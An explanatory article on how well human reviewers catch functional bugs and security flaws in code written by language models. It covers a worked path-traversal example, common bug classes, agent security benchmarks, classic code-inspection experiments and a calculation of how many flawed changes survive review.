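# Human review of model-written code for bugs and security flaws

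## What reviewing model-written code involves

In code review, someone reads a program, or a change to one, and decides whether to accept it. Software teams have done this for decades, mostly with code that colleagues wrote, but language models now write much of the code that people review. A colleague who submits a change has normally run it and can explain why it looks as it does, whereas the reviewer of model-written code is often the first person to read it.

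### Four situations

Programmers make the quickest judgments inside the code editor, where they accept or reject inline completions, which are pieces of code that an assistant proposes at the cursor. In Cursor, a code editor built around language models, the model makes a prediction whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and pressing Tab accepts it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports over 400 million requests per day. Completion is also the most widely used feature of GitHub's assistant Copilot, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. The programmer sees a few lines in context and usually has a fair idea of what belongs there. A suggestion that takes longer to check than to type saves no time, so programmers tend to give suggestions only a glance. Rejecting a good suggestion means some extra typing, but accepting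 a bad one puts a bug in the file, where a test or a colleague may still find it. Cursor trains its completion model on what users accept and reject, so there a wrong acceptance also becomes training data.

Someone who asks a chat assistant for code gets more to read, typically a whole function or script with an explanation. They can take their time reading it, run it and ask follow-up questions before copying it into a project. But people often ask for code in a language or library they don't know well, which makes the answer hard for them to judge. The explanation is of limited help because it comes from the same model and can contain the same mistake. A script for the person's own use may also never have a second reader.

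A coding agent is a model that edits files, runs commands and delivers a finished change with little step-by-step direction. The change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal that is reviewed before it is merged into the shared code. The reviewer sees the lines the agent added and removed, which may span many files, along with the agent's description of the change and the results of any automatic tests. If the reviewer approves a change that contains a bug, the bug enters the shared code and may reach users. Rejecting a correct change causes delay, and the agent may break working code while trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

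Many teams require a set number of approvals before a merge. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person the agent asks for a review cannot give one of these approvals, so another reviewer must. That reviewer has traditionally been a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's reviewing model give one of the required approvals. If the author then pushes new commits, GitHub dismisses the model's approval as it would a person's.

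Companies pay raters to judge model answers, including code the raters will never use, and use those judgments to train or evaluate a model. The common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters score or rank answers, the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict their ratings, and the developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. The rater sees a stranger's question and an answer, often a short piece of code with no project around it. Raters can have a good deal of time to review it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers wrote critiques of model-written code and spent a median of around fifty minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they reported a median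 of five years' experience with Python.

When a rater passes buggy code, the training data gains a bad answer with a good score, and no broken program or complaint exposes the mistake. If raters miss the same kind of bug often enough, the reward model learns to score it well, and training pushes the code-writing model toward producing it for everyone. Marking sound code as buggy also does harm, because it penalises good answers.

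### Bugs, vulnerabilities and verdicts

A functional bug makes a program do something other than what was asked. For example, a sorting function might drop the last item of a list. Programmers usually check for these bugs with a test suite, a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results.

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use to break a program's security, even if the program works normally for honest users. The American nonprofit MITRE maintains the standard numbered list of types of security weakness, called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, while a similar-looking CVE number identifies one publicly known vulnerability in one product.

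For any particular bug that might be in the code, a review can end in four ways:

| | Reviewer reports the bug | Reviewer does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **The bug is there** | Caught bug | Missed bug |
| **The bug is not there** | False alarm | Correct silence |

Recall and precision summarise a reviewer's performance over many cases. Recall is the share of the real bugs present that the reviewer reports, and precision is the share of reported bugs that are real. Suppose a file contains ten bugs and a reviewer makes eight reports, of which six are right. Recall is then 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%. Neither figure means much alone, because a reviewer who flags every line will have perfect recall but raise many false alarms.

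Review is judged bug by bug. A reviewer who rejects a faulty program because of an imaginary problem has made the right decision about the program, but has missed the real bug and raised a false alarm. The author will "fix" the imaginary problem and resubmit the program with the bug still in it.

Precision also depends on how common bugs are, even when the reviewer's skill stays the same. For example, a reviewer might catch the bug in 80% of faulty functions and raise a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 functions are faulty, the reviewer catches 400 bugs and raises 50 false alarms, for a precision of 89%. If only 50 are faulty, the same reviewer catches 40 bugs and raises 95 false alarms, and precision falls to 30%. Precision measured on a collection full of bugs is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary work, where most functions may be sound. Recall is hard to measure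 for a different reason, which is that somebody has to know about the bugs the reviewer missed.

Vulnerabilities are harder to notice than functional bugs because the program appears to work. A functional bug often shows up in normal use, and the person who asked for the code can recognise the wrong result. A vulnerable program may give honest users the right results for years. The flaw appears only on an input that an attacker chooses, so a reviewer has to think of that input while reading code that otherwise works. The attacker's task is easier because one working input is enough.

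### The /safedir function

A small example shows the difference. The task is to write a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. It comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), a user study of programmers with an AI assistant. The version below is condensed from a GPT-4 answer. A critic model flagged the flaw in that answer in work by McAleese and colleagues.

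```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full)
```

The function converts the path it receives to an absolute path, which begins at the root of the file system, and checks whether the result starts with `/safedir`. It opens `/safedir/notes.txt` but raises an error for `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Unix machine. In both cases, the function does what was requested.

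A careful reviewer will next try `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. In a path, two dots mean "go up one directory", so this one begins inside `/safedir` and ends outside it. This is the classic form of path traversal, number 22 on the CWE list. MITRE's *CWE-22* includes an example of a Java program that deletes any file whose path begins with `/safe_dir/`, which an attacker can exploit with `/safe_dir/../important.dat`. The Python function rejects the reviewer's path because it calls `abspath` before the comparison, which resolves the dots and leaves `/etc/passwd`.

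The code now visibly handles the well-known attack, but two other inputs still get through. A reviewer could reasonably stop before finding them, because the code looks fairly good.

The first is `/safedir-old/secrets`, which is in a different directory, perhaps an old backup. `startswith` compares characters, not whole directory names. The first eight characters of the path are `/safedir`, so the function opens the file.

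The second input uses a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another location. Suppose `/safedir` contains a link called `reports` that points to `/etc`, and the function receives `/safedir/reports/passwd`. According to the documentation for Python's *os.path*, `abspath` cleans up the path by string manipulation, so it does not replace links with their targets. The path therefore comes out unchanged and passes the check. Then `open` follows the link, and the caller gets `/etc/passwd`. An attacker who can put files into `/safedir`, for instance by uploading an archive, may be able to plant such a link. An administrator may also have already created one for convenience.

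A reviewer who checks only that each line does what it appears to do would miss both flaws. Whether an attacker can exploit them depends on which neighbouring directories exist on the machine and who can create links there. The obvious tests would miss them too, since tests that open a permitted file, refuse `/etc/passwd` and refuse the path with two dots would all pass.

These holes could also be considered functional bugs, because the request forbids access outside `/safedir`. Perry and colleagues, however, count an answer as correct if it opens files in `/safedir`, and treat the restriction as a security requirement. By their grading, the function above is correct but only partially secure, since it blocks `..` and allows symbolic links.

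The repair is to resolve links first and then compare whole path components, meaning the names between the slashes:

```python
import os

SAFE = os.path.realpath("/safedir")

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.realpath(path, strict=True)
    if os.path.commonpath([SAFE, full]) != SAFE:
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full)
```

Here `realpath` replaces every link with the place it points to, so `/safedir/reports/passwd` becomes `/etc/passwd` before the check. With `strict` set, it raises an error if it cannot resolve the whole path; by default it would return the path with the remainder unresolved. Then `commonpath` finds the longest path the two locations share. For `/safedir` and `/safedir-old/secrets`, that is only the root, `/`, because `safedir` and `safedir-old` are different names, so the function rejects the path. MITRE also recommends putting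 a path into its canonical form before validating it.

Partial repairs are easy to mistake for this one. Adding a slash, so that the original code tests for `/safedir/`, excludes the neighbouring directory but does nothing about links. Using `commonpath` while keeping `abspath` has the same flaw. A similarly named Python function, `commonprefix`, is worse because it compares character by character and would let `/safedir-old` back in. Python's documentation warns that this method is not secure for the purpose. The function has been in the standard library for at least 35 years, and Larson (2026), in *Deprecate confusing APIs like os.path.commonprefix()*, blames it for security problems even in programs whose developers were trying to prevent them. A reviewer has to notice whether the code calls `commonpath` or `commonprefix` and know why the difference matters.

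Even with the full repair, someone with write access to `/safedir` could swap in a link after the check and before the file opens. The reviewer would have to find out who has that access to decide whether the risk justifies more complicated code.

Both holes have appeared in released software. In July 2025, they were recorded in the same program, a file server that gives language models access to chosen directories. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes how a caller could reach files in a directory whose name began with the name of a permitted one, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes how a caller could use symbolic links to reach files outside the permitted directories. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the same prefix mistake in its directory check until a later version fixed it.

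## What goes wrong in model-written code

The security flaws in the `/safedir` function come from unsafe handling of input, a common mistake in model-written code. Some other common mistakes also create security flaws, while others only make a program behave incorrectly.

### Functional bugs

In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) classified 5,072 bugs in code written by seven models from 2023 and 2024. The most common type was code that ran but gave wrong results, and the rarest was Python syntax errors. Misread requests and faulty logic caused the largest group of bugs. The proportions describe those older models, but reviewers can still use the categories as a checklist.

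One request was to turn a tuple (a fixed list) of positive integers into a single integer, with the example that `(1, 2, 3)` becomes `123`. A model wrote essentially this:

```python
def tuple_to_int(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result = result * 10 + n
    return result
```

The function returns the correct result for the example and for every other tuple of single digits. The request was to join the numbers as written, so `(4, 56)` should give 456, but the function returns 96. A reviewer who checks the code only against the example will approve it despite the **misread requirement**.

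A **missed edge case** is a fault on an unusual but legitimate input. This function, adapted from another in the same collection, moves the last items of a list to the front:

```python
def rotate_right(items, n):
    shift = n % len(items)
    return items[-shift:] + items[:-shift]
```

An empty list has length zero, so the first line divides by zero and the program crashes. On one set of short interview-style problems, missing checks for cases like this made up 54% of the misunderstanding and logic errors.

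Models also **misuse or invent library calls**, often by analogy:

```python
def find_min_diff(tup, n):
    tup.sort()
```

A model may call a method that doesn't exist, such as `sort` on a Python tuple. The call fails the first time it runs, so a coding agent that runs its own code will usually find the mistake before a reviewer does. A call to a real function that does something slightly different from what was intended, such as `commonprefix` in place of `commonpath`, raises no such error.

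The last class is **damage to code elsewhere**. Suppose an agent tidies up a lookup function:

```python
def find_user(name):
    return users.get(name)   # previously: return users[name]
```

The old version raised an error for an unknown name, and the new one returns `None`. If a login routine in another file relied on that error to reject unknown users, it may now let them in. The changed line looks harmless, perhaps even an improvement, and the reviewer has to find the login routine to see the problem.

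### Vulnerabilities

A **missing access check** is hard to see because the fault is a line that isn't there. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, gives an example from Home Assistant, a home-automation program whose error log can contain sensitive data. In simplified form, the code was:

```python
log_file = settings.get("error_log_file")
if log_file:
    web_server.add_static_file("/api/error_log", log_file)
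```

The code makes the log available at a web address, and the web server delivers static files without checking who requested them, so anyone on the network could read the log. A reviewer would have to know this about the server already, because it can't be seen in these three lines. People wrote the original code, but when Compagna's company, the security vendor Endor Labs, had coding agents write the feature again, only one combination of agent and model did so securely.

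**Unsafe input handling** lets text from a user become part of a command, file path or database query. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, asked seven tools for a function that checks whether a web address responds. IBM's watsonx produced one that began like this:

```python
def ping_url(url):
    pong = os.system("ping " + url)
```

If someone enters `example.com; cat /etc/passwd` as the address, the operating system runs the ping and then prints the list of user accounts. Amazon's CodeWhisperer wrote 43 lines for the same request, including checks on the input and a safer way to run the command.

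**Weak cryptography** often looks respectable:

```python
stored = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

SHA-256 is a sound hash function, so nobody can practically turn its output back into the password. It is also very fast, which helps an attacker who has stolen the database try billions of guesses. Password hashes such as Argon2id and bcrypt are deliberately slow. The line also lacks a salt, a random value that makes identical passwords produce different hashes. Morkonda and colleagues found many snippets with one or both faults, and others that stored passwords as plain text.

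**Invented packages** are a security problem as well as a nuisance. Suppose a model recommends this command and nobody has published a package of that name:

```
pip install flask-upload-guard
```

When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails at first. But an attacker who notices that models recommend the name can register it and upload malicious code, and the installation then succeeds. A reviewer therefore needs to check who publishes an unfamiliar package, because its existence is little evidence that it is safe.

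### How often agents produce working but insecure code

The usual starting point is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), in which Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot unfinished C and Python programs built around common security weaknesses. About 40% of its completions contained a vulnerability. Copilot was then an inline completion tool, the tasks called for about 20 lines in a single file, and the researchers did not measure whether the code worked. Researchers have since moved to testing whole applications and changes to large projects, and they usually check both whether the code works and whether it is secure.

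*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had models write the server side of 28 web applications in 14 frameworks each, 392 tasks in all. It ran functional tests on each program and then attacked it. The attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the functional tests. One task is a calculator. A program that passes the user's formula to Python's `eval` function will do the arithmetic correctly, but it will also run any code an attacker sends.

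Later runs look better, though they cover few programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs on the 28 applications, without a security reminder in the prompt. Exploits succeeded against 9 of 26, 7 of 23 and 6 of 24 working programs, or 30% overall.

Changes to existing projects are harder. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 vulnerabilities that people had introduced into open-source Python projects and later fixed. The projects average 236,000 lines. For each vulnerability, the researchers went back to the version before the fix, removed the affected feature and asked an agent to write it again. The prompt included a general reminder about security but did not name the weakness. A solution counts as secure only if it passes both the functional tests and the security tests, which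 come from the original fix.

With SWE-agent, an open-source research agent, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of tasks and code that both worked and was secure for 11.8%. One of its failures was a password check for Django, a widely used web framework. For accounts without a usable password, the function returned immediately, skipping the dummy calculation that the secure version performs. The difference in response time lets an attacker work out which usernames exist. The function would pass a functional test that checks only its return value.

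Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) extends SusVibes to 200 tasks and newer models. Compagna reports the September run with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports a run with OpenAI's coding agent. The last column below gives the share of working solutions that failed the security tests.

| Agent and model | Reported by | Working | Working and secure | Insecure among working |
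|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Endor Labs | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Compagna | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | Compagna | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Agents have improved at both function and security, but reviewers still face about as many cases of code that works but is insecure. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such code on about 48 of every 100 tasks, and Fable 5.1 on about 50. The number hasn't fallen because agents now produce working code for many tasks they used to fail outright, some of it insecure.

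Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in low scores. But the fixes are public, and a model may have memorized them, which would make scores too high. Endor Labs removes solutions it judges to be memorized or copied. Fable 5.1 scored 41.3% for working, secure code before this correction.

The problem occurs in C and C++ as well as Python. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) contains 105 tasks from 41 projects in those languages, and the best agent tested produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks.

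More explicit instructions help somewhat. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which weakness to avoid, its score for working, secure code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer solutions worked. In the 2026 runs on the BaxBench applications, reminders written to match the security tests raised the share of working programs that were secure from 70% to 84%. But working programs fell from 73 to 58, so the number that were both working and secure fell slightly, from 51 to 49.

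### Why published rates differ

Other published figures vary widely. Veracode, which sells application security tools, reports in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) that roughly 44% of tasks produced a known vulnerability. Morkonda and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 73% to 90% of snippets, depending on the tool. Their study shows that such figures depend heavily on the method.

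One study used 81 prompts that other researchers had derived from Pearce and colleagues' scenarios to elicit 12 types of weakness. Some prompts nearly specify the flaw. For example, one describes a function that takes a name from the web address and "opens the file images/name". Google's Gemini followed that description literally, which allows path traversal, whereas watsonx used a library function that blocks it. A high rate of flaws on such prompts shows that the tools often fail to correct a dangerous request, but it doesn't show how often they introduce flaws when given ordinary requests. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also used prompts covering situations likely to produce buggy or insecure code, and almost half of the snippets from five models had bugs.

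The tools in the seven-way comparison were also old by 2026, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, to look for some weaknesses and GPT-4o to look for others, then checked the findings by hand. They ran no functional tests or exploits. GPT-4o produced 436 of the 995 findings, including some about its own code. CodeQL and GPT-4o can both raise false alarms and miss real flaws.

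About a quarter of all findings concerned the debug mode of Flask, a Python web framework. Debug mode gives the programmer an interactive console, which on a public server could let a stranger run code. It is normal in an example meant for the programmer's own machine, and some snippets included a comment saying to turn it off before release. Whether to count it as a flaw depends on how someone will use the code, which a snippet doesn't show. Debug mode can't explain the whole result, because CodeWhisperer never turned it on and 73% of its snippets still had a finding.

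When a model judges code, the rate of problems it reports can also depend almost entirely on the judge. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) told Claude Code to list up to five problems in each of nine scripts. It listed 45, the most the instructions allowed, so the total is weak evidence of how many problems the scripts had. The paper reports that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities, but the 17 entries left after merging duplicates included dead code and a missing time limit on web requests.

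Working exploits are better evidence because a successful attack demonstrates the flaw, though a failed one shows only that the attack didn't work. von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) therefore treat exploit-based security scores as upper bounds in *AutoBaxBuilder*. Their new model-written exploits for the BaxBench tasks matched or outdid the experts' originals, which lowered the bound. SusVibes has a similar limit because its tests check for the historical flaw and may miss new ones. *SecureVibeBench* adds a static analysis tool to look for those.

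Security scores also depend on whether each requirement is counted separately or a single failure makes the whole result insecure. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application six times each and ran 33 exploit tests on the results. Amplifying, the publisher, reports that Claude Code met 84.7% of the 25 main security requirements and Codex 83.3%. These scores are far higher than those on SusVibes, but the average application still failed about four requirements, and a single failure would make it insecure by the SusVibes rule. The framework mattered more than the agent. Applications built with FastAPI met 92% to 96% of the requirements, while those built with Next.js met 73% to 75%.

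### Comparison with human-written code

None of these rates shows whether models write less secure code than people. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, say a fair test would give people and models the same instructions, including the same hints about security, and run their code in the same environment. The code should pass functional tests before anyone judges its security. The people should have experience suited to the comparison, since a model that beats students may not beat senior engineers. Both people and models should be sampled repeatedly because neither gives the same answer every time.

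Earlier comparisons of model-written and human-written code have limitations, and their results conflict. Cotroneo and colleagues analysed over 500,000 samples, but gave the models descriptions and function headers taken from the finished human code, so the models and the programmers had different tasks. Licorish and colleagues used the same 72 tasks for models and humans, but one person wrote all the human answers. According to Morkonda and colleagues, Asare and colleagues found that models performed much like human developers on security, with small differences between types of vulnerability.

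People wrote every feature in SusVibes first, but their scores can't serve as a human baseline because Zhao and colleagues kept only tasks where the human version worked and failed the security tests. The original programmers therefore score 100% for function and 0% for security. Fable 5.1 avoided the original programmer's security mistake in more than a third of Endor Labs' tasks. Other programmers might have avoided it too, but nobody has measured how many would.

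## How many bugs a human reviewer finds

A competent programmer who carefully reads a short, unfamiliar program can expect to find about half of its functional bugs. This estimate comes from controlled experiments in which the researchers already knew the bugs, either from a record of the original programmer's mistakes or because they had planted some themselves. People wrote all of the code, much of it in languages that few programmers now use, so the estimate is only a starting point for model-written code.

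### The classic experiments

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 74 people look for 34 bugs in four programs of 145 to 365 lines. Thirty-two were professionals from NASA and a contractor, with ten years' experience on average, and the rest were advanced students. Each person worked on three programs and used a different method on each. In one method, people read the code without running it. They worked out what each small block did, combined those descriptions into an account of the whole program, and compared it with the written specification. In the other two, people tested the program, choosing inputs either from the specification or to execute every statement in the code.

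Participants found 50% of the bugs on average. Readers found 54%, and the professionals among them found about 60%. When the professionals tested the code instead of reading it, they found about 50% with the first kind of testing and 39% with the second. Some people found every bug in a program, and others found none. After each session, the professionals estimated that they had found 75% of the bugs on average, but they had found 50%.

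One of the programs, a text formatter, used the letter "z" as padding, so it ignored any line of input that began with "z". Its misspelled error message, "word to long", also counted as a bug. The code had no comments, which made it harder to read than usual, but other conditions made the task easier. Participants had a complete specification and a self-contained program, they spent an average of more than three hours on each program, and finding bugs was their only task.

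The formatter came from an earlier experiment by Myers (1978), *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, which tested 59 highly experienced professionals. The program was only 63 statements long and had 15 bugs, but participants found about a third of them on average, according to Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*. Teams of three who read the code and then met to discuss it did about as well as people who ran the program, but took longer per bug. Part of the gap between this third and Basili and Selby's half may come from the list of bugs. Basili and Selby left out some of Myers's more controversial ones, and reviewers are unlikely to report something they don't consider a bug.

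Later experiments with students gave similar figures for reading. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports eight runs of the comparison, six of which included a reading task. The programs were 146 to 209 lines of C with seven bugs each. Readers found 47% of the bugs, while the two testing methods scored 78% and 79%.

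The scoring in Juristo's experiment favoured testing, because a student who tested got credit for any input that would expose a bug, whereas a reader had to report the bug. Testers often fail to notice a wrong result. In Basili and Selby's experiment, they noticed only 70% of the bugs that were visible in their own output, and in a 1976 experiment by Hetzel, which Lott and Rombach describe, participants noticed about half. If Juristo's students had noticed 70% of the bugs their inputs exposed, their testing score would have been about 55%.

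### From inspections to pull requests

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published a formal procedure for reading code in groups, known as the Fagan inspection. A moderator plans the session and keeps the group on topic. Members first study the code alone. When they meet, one of them, the reader, paraphrases it aloud at a steady pace so that the group doesn't skim it. The group records bugs but does not discuss how to fix them. The code's author fixes them afterwards, and someone checks the fixes. A session should last no more than two hours, with at most two a day.

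*An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection* (So, Lim and colleagues, 1995) tested a reduced version with three teams of two. Each team inspected four versions of the same Pascal program, 573 to 906 lines long. The easy bugs were already gone, so this code is closer to what a reviewer sees after a coding agent has run its own tests. Other researchers had run each version on more than a million random inputs, and on average the versions gave the right answer over 99.99% of the time, but each still had four known bugs.

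On average, the three teams found 46% of the 16 known bugs and raised one false alarm each. One team found 13 bugs, another found seven and the third found two. The members of the team that found two were professionals with four years' experience each. The team that found 13 was a pair of graduate students, one of whom had worked in industry for three years.

One team also found a bug that nobody had known about. In simplified form, the code was:

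```python
if not close(xa, xb) and close(xb, xc):
    slope_ab = (ya - yb) / (xa - xc)
```

The second line should compute the slope between points a and b, so it should divide by `xa - xb`. The mistake is hard to catch by testing because this line runs only when `xb` and `xc` are equal to within a small tolerance. The wrong formula then gives almost the right answer, and the difference matters only for rare inputs. Three people had read this version in an earlier experiment without reporting the bug.

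Most organisations have since replaced inspections with lighter pull request reviews, in which reviewers read a change when it suits them and leave written comments. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes the results of these reviews as less predictable and cautions that findings about inspections don't transfer directly to them. Pull request reviews omit the meeting and the slow paraphrase, so the procedure doesn't make reviewers read every line.

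Reviewers of pull requests also spend much of their effort on things other than bugs. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Beller and colleagues, which found that most changes made in response to review improve the code's structure or documentation, and only a minority affect what the program does. Teams also use review to share knowledge and keep track of each other's work. None of this shows what share of bugs reviewers find. Functional changes may be rare because reviewers overlook bugs, or because authors have already removed most of them by testing.

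### What makes recall higher or lower

Some code is much harder to review than other code. Across all three methods, Basili and Selby's professionals found about 75% of the bugs in a set of list-handling routines, 47% in the text formatter and 28% in a program that maintained a database of references. The database program was more than twice as long as either of the others, which fits the common advice to keep changes small.

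Besides length, the programs differed in how easy their bugs were to spot. Three of the seven bugs in the list routines appeared when a list held exactly one element, so anyone who thought of that case had a good chance of finding all three. Several bugs in the database program were harder to see because they were missing checks, such as one for duplicate keys. In the study by Juristo and colleagues, readers did best on a short program that stored data in a tree and much worse on one of similar length that stored a table of names. The researchers couldn't explain why.

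People who took longer did not find more bugs, either in Basili and Selby's experiment or in the inspections by So and colleagues. This is weak evidence that speed is harmless. Participants largely set their own pace, so a slow reader may have been thorough or may have been stuck. They also worked slowly by modern standards. Basili and Selby's professionals reviewed roughly 80 lines an hour. Someone who reviews a 400-line pull request in half an hour is working ten times as fast, a speed these experiments don't cover.

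Experience helped only modestly. Basili and Selby's most experienced group found an average of 5.0 bugs per program, compared with 4.2 for the middle group and 3.9 for the junior one. Years of experience correlated only weakly with the number of bugs found (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so a team can't assume that its most senior member is its best reviewer.

Knowing the project is a different kind of experience, and it probably matters more for some bugs. A reviewer who knew the login routine would immediately see the danger in the earlier `find_user` change. The classic experiments can't show how much this helps, because the participants read programs that were new to them. Those programs were also small enough to hold in mind more or less whole, which is often impossible with a change that touches many files.

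The evidence that checklists help reviewers is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one study in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, and others that found no significant benefit. Telling reviewers what to look for can help them a great deal in finding vulnerabilities, but finding functional bugs is a separate skill.

### Model-written code

Khojah and colleagues tested whether reviewers behave differently when they believe that a model wrote the code. They asked 32 software professionals from 20 organisations to review four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers labelled some passages as model-generated and showed the supposed prompt, but people had written all of the code. The researchers had then added bugs and style problems to it. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others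 saw the same passage without it, which separates the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

Eye tracking showed that participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. But their eyes moved across the code in much the same way, which the researchers take to mean that they were no more thorough. Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt, some as a list of requirements to check. This is a sensible way to look for misread requirements, but it can't reveal requirements missing from the prompt.

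The researchers did not record whether participants found the planted bugs, so it is unclear whether the extra attention helped. It might have, because in earlier eye-tracking research cited in the paper, people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs. But in another cited study, reviewers who believed that a machine had produced a change looked less at the code and more at the tests, which would make them worse at finding bugs that the tests miss.

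Recall on a current agent's code could therefore be higher or lower than 50%. Agents tend to write tidy code with explanatory comments, which is easier to follow. But the bugs that get past an agent's own tests are more likely to resemble the slope error than a crash on the first line. Without a direct measurement, 50% is a reasonable working assumption for a careful reader of a small change, though it is probably too high for someone who skims a large one.

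### How many approved changes are still flawed

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 changes each contain one functional bug, and that a reviewer rejects a flawed change whenever they find its bug. With 50% recall, the reviewer rejects 150 flawed changes and approves the other 150. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of the 700 sound changes because of false alarms, they approve the other 630. Review then reduces the share of flawed changes from 30% to 19% (150 of the 780 approved), but 70 sound changes are rejected.

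The general formula, where *p* is the share of changes that are flawed, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of sound changes that the reviewer rejects, is:

```
flawed share of approved changes = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]
```

The table keeps the other assumptions the same and varies only recall.

| Recall | Flawed changes approved | Sound changes approved | Flawed share of approvals |
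|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 200 | 630 | 24% |
| 50% | 150 | 630 | 19% |
| 60% | 120 | 630 | 16% |
| 75% | 75 | 630 | 11% |
| 90% | 30 | 630 | 5% |

When a reviewer becomes more suspicious but no better at spotting flaws, a slightly larger share of the approved changes is flawed. If recall stays at 50% but the reviewer rejects 20% of sound changes, that share rises from 19% to 21%, because fewer sound changes are approved.

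Better code from the agent helps as much as better review. The strongest agents in Endor Labs' 2026 benchmark failed the functional tests on 13% to 18% of tasks. If 15% of changes are flawed and the reviewer is the same as before, about 9% of approved changes are flawed. Good tests would catch some of the flawed changes before a person saw them.

The calculation is too optimistic for changes with several bugs. If a change has three bugs and the reviewer has an independent 50% chance of finding each, they will find all three only one time in eight. Usually they will find one or two and send the change back, and the author will fix those and resubmit it with the rest still there. The reviewer may then check the second version more quickly, since they have already read most of it.

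### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of missing a bug, both will miss it 25% of the time, so together they find 75% of the bugs. In the example above, adding the second reviewer would cut the number of flawed changes approved from 150 to 75. But the number of needless rejections could nearly double if either reviewer can block a change and they raise different false alarms.

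Real reviewers do worse than this because they tend to find the same bugs. Suppose that half of the bugs are easy, and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer finds 10%. Each reviewer has 50% recall overall. Two reviewers together find 99% of the easy bugs but only 19% of the hard ones, for a combined recall of 59%. The second reviewer adds nine percentage points instead of 25 because the first reviewer already found most of the same bugs.

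In the inspections by So and colleagues, the best team found 13 of the 16 known bugs, and the other two teams added at most one. With only three bugs left to find, so small an addition could easily be chance. One of the weaker teams did find the slope error, which the best team had missed. Juristo and colleagues saw more variety among their students. Every bug was found by at least one student, and bugs that were easy for one group were sometimes hard for another. Two reviewers with 50% recall will therefore probably find more than half of the bugs between them but fewer than three quarters.

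The most effective arrangement in Myers's experiment, in both bugs found and cost, was to have two people test the program separately and then pool their results. Pull request tools usually show each reviewer the comments and approvals others have already left, which makes it easy for the second reviewer to rely on the first. To get the full benefit of a second reviewer, a team would need to have them read the change before seeing the first reviewer's comments.

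## Finding security flaws by reading code

A reviewer's chance of finding a vulnerability depends heavily on its type and on whether anyone has asked for a security review. Two experiments planted four vulnerabilities in total. When nobody had mentioned security, 65% of reviewers found the easiest one and 3% found the hardest. For two of the flaws, the researchers also asked some reviewers to look for security problems, and the share who found the flaw rose from 3% to 46% for one and from 21% to 61% for the other. As in the experiments on functional bugs, people wrote all of the code.

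### Thirty reviewers and seven vulnerabilities

In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. SQL injection lets text from a user change the meaning of a database query. Cross-site scripting lets one user's text run as a program in another user's browser. Cross-site request forgery lets a hostile website send requests to another site in the name of a user who is logged in there.

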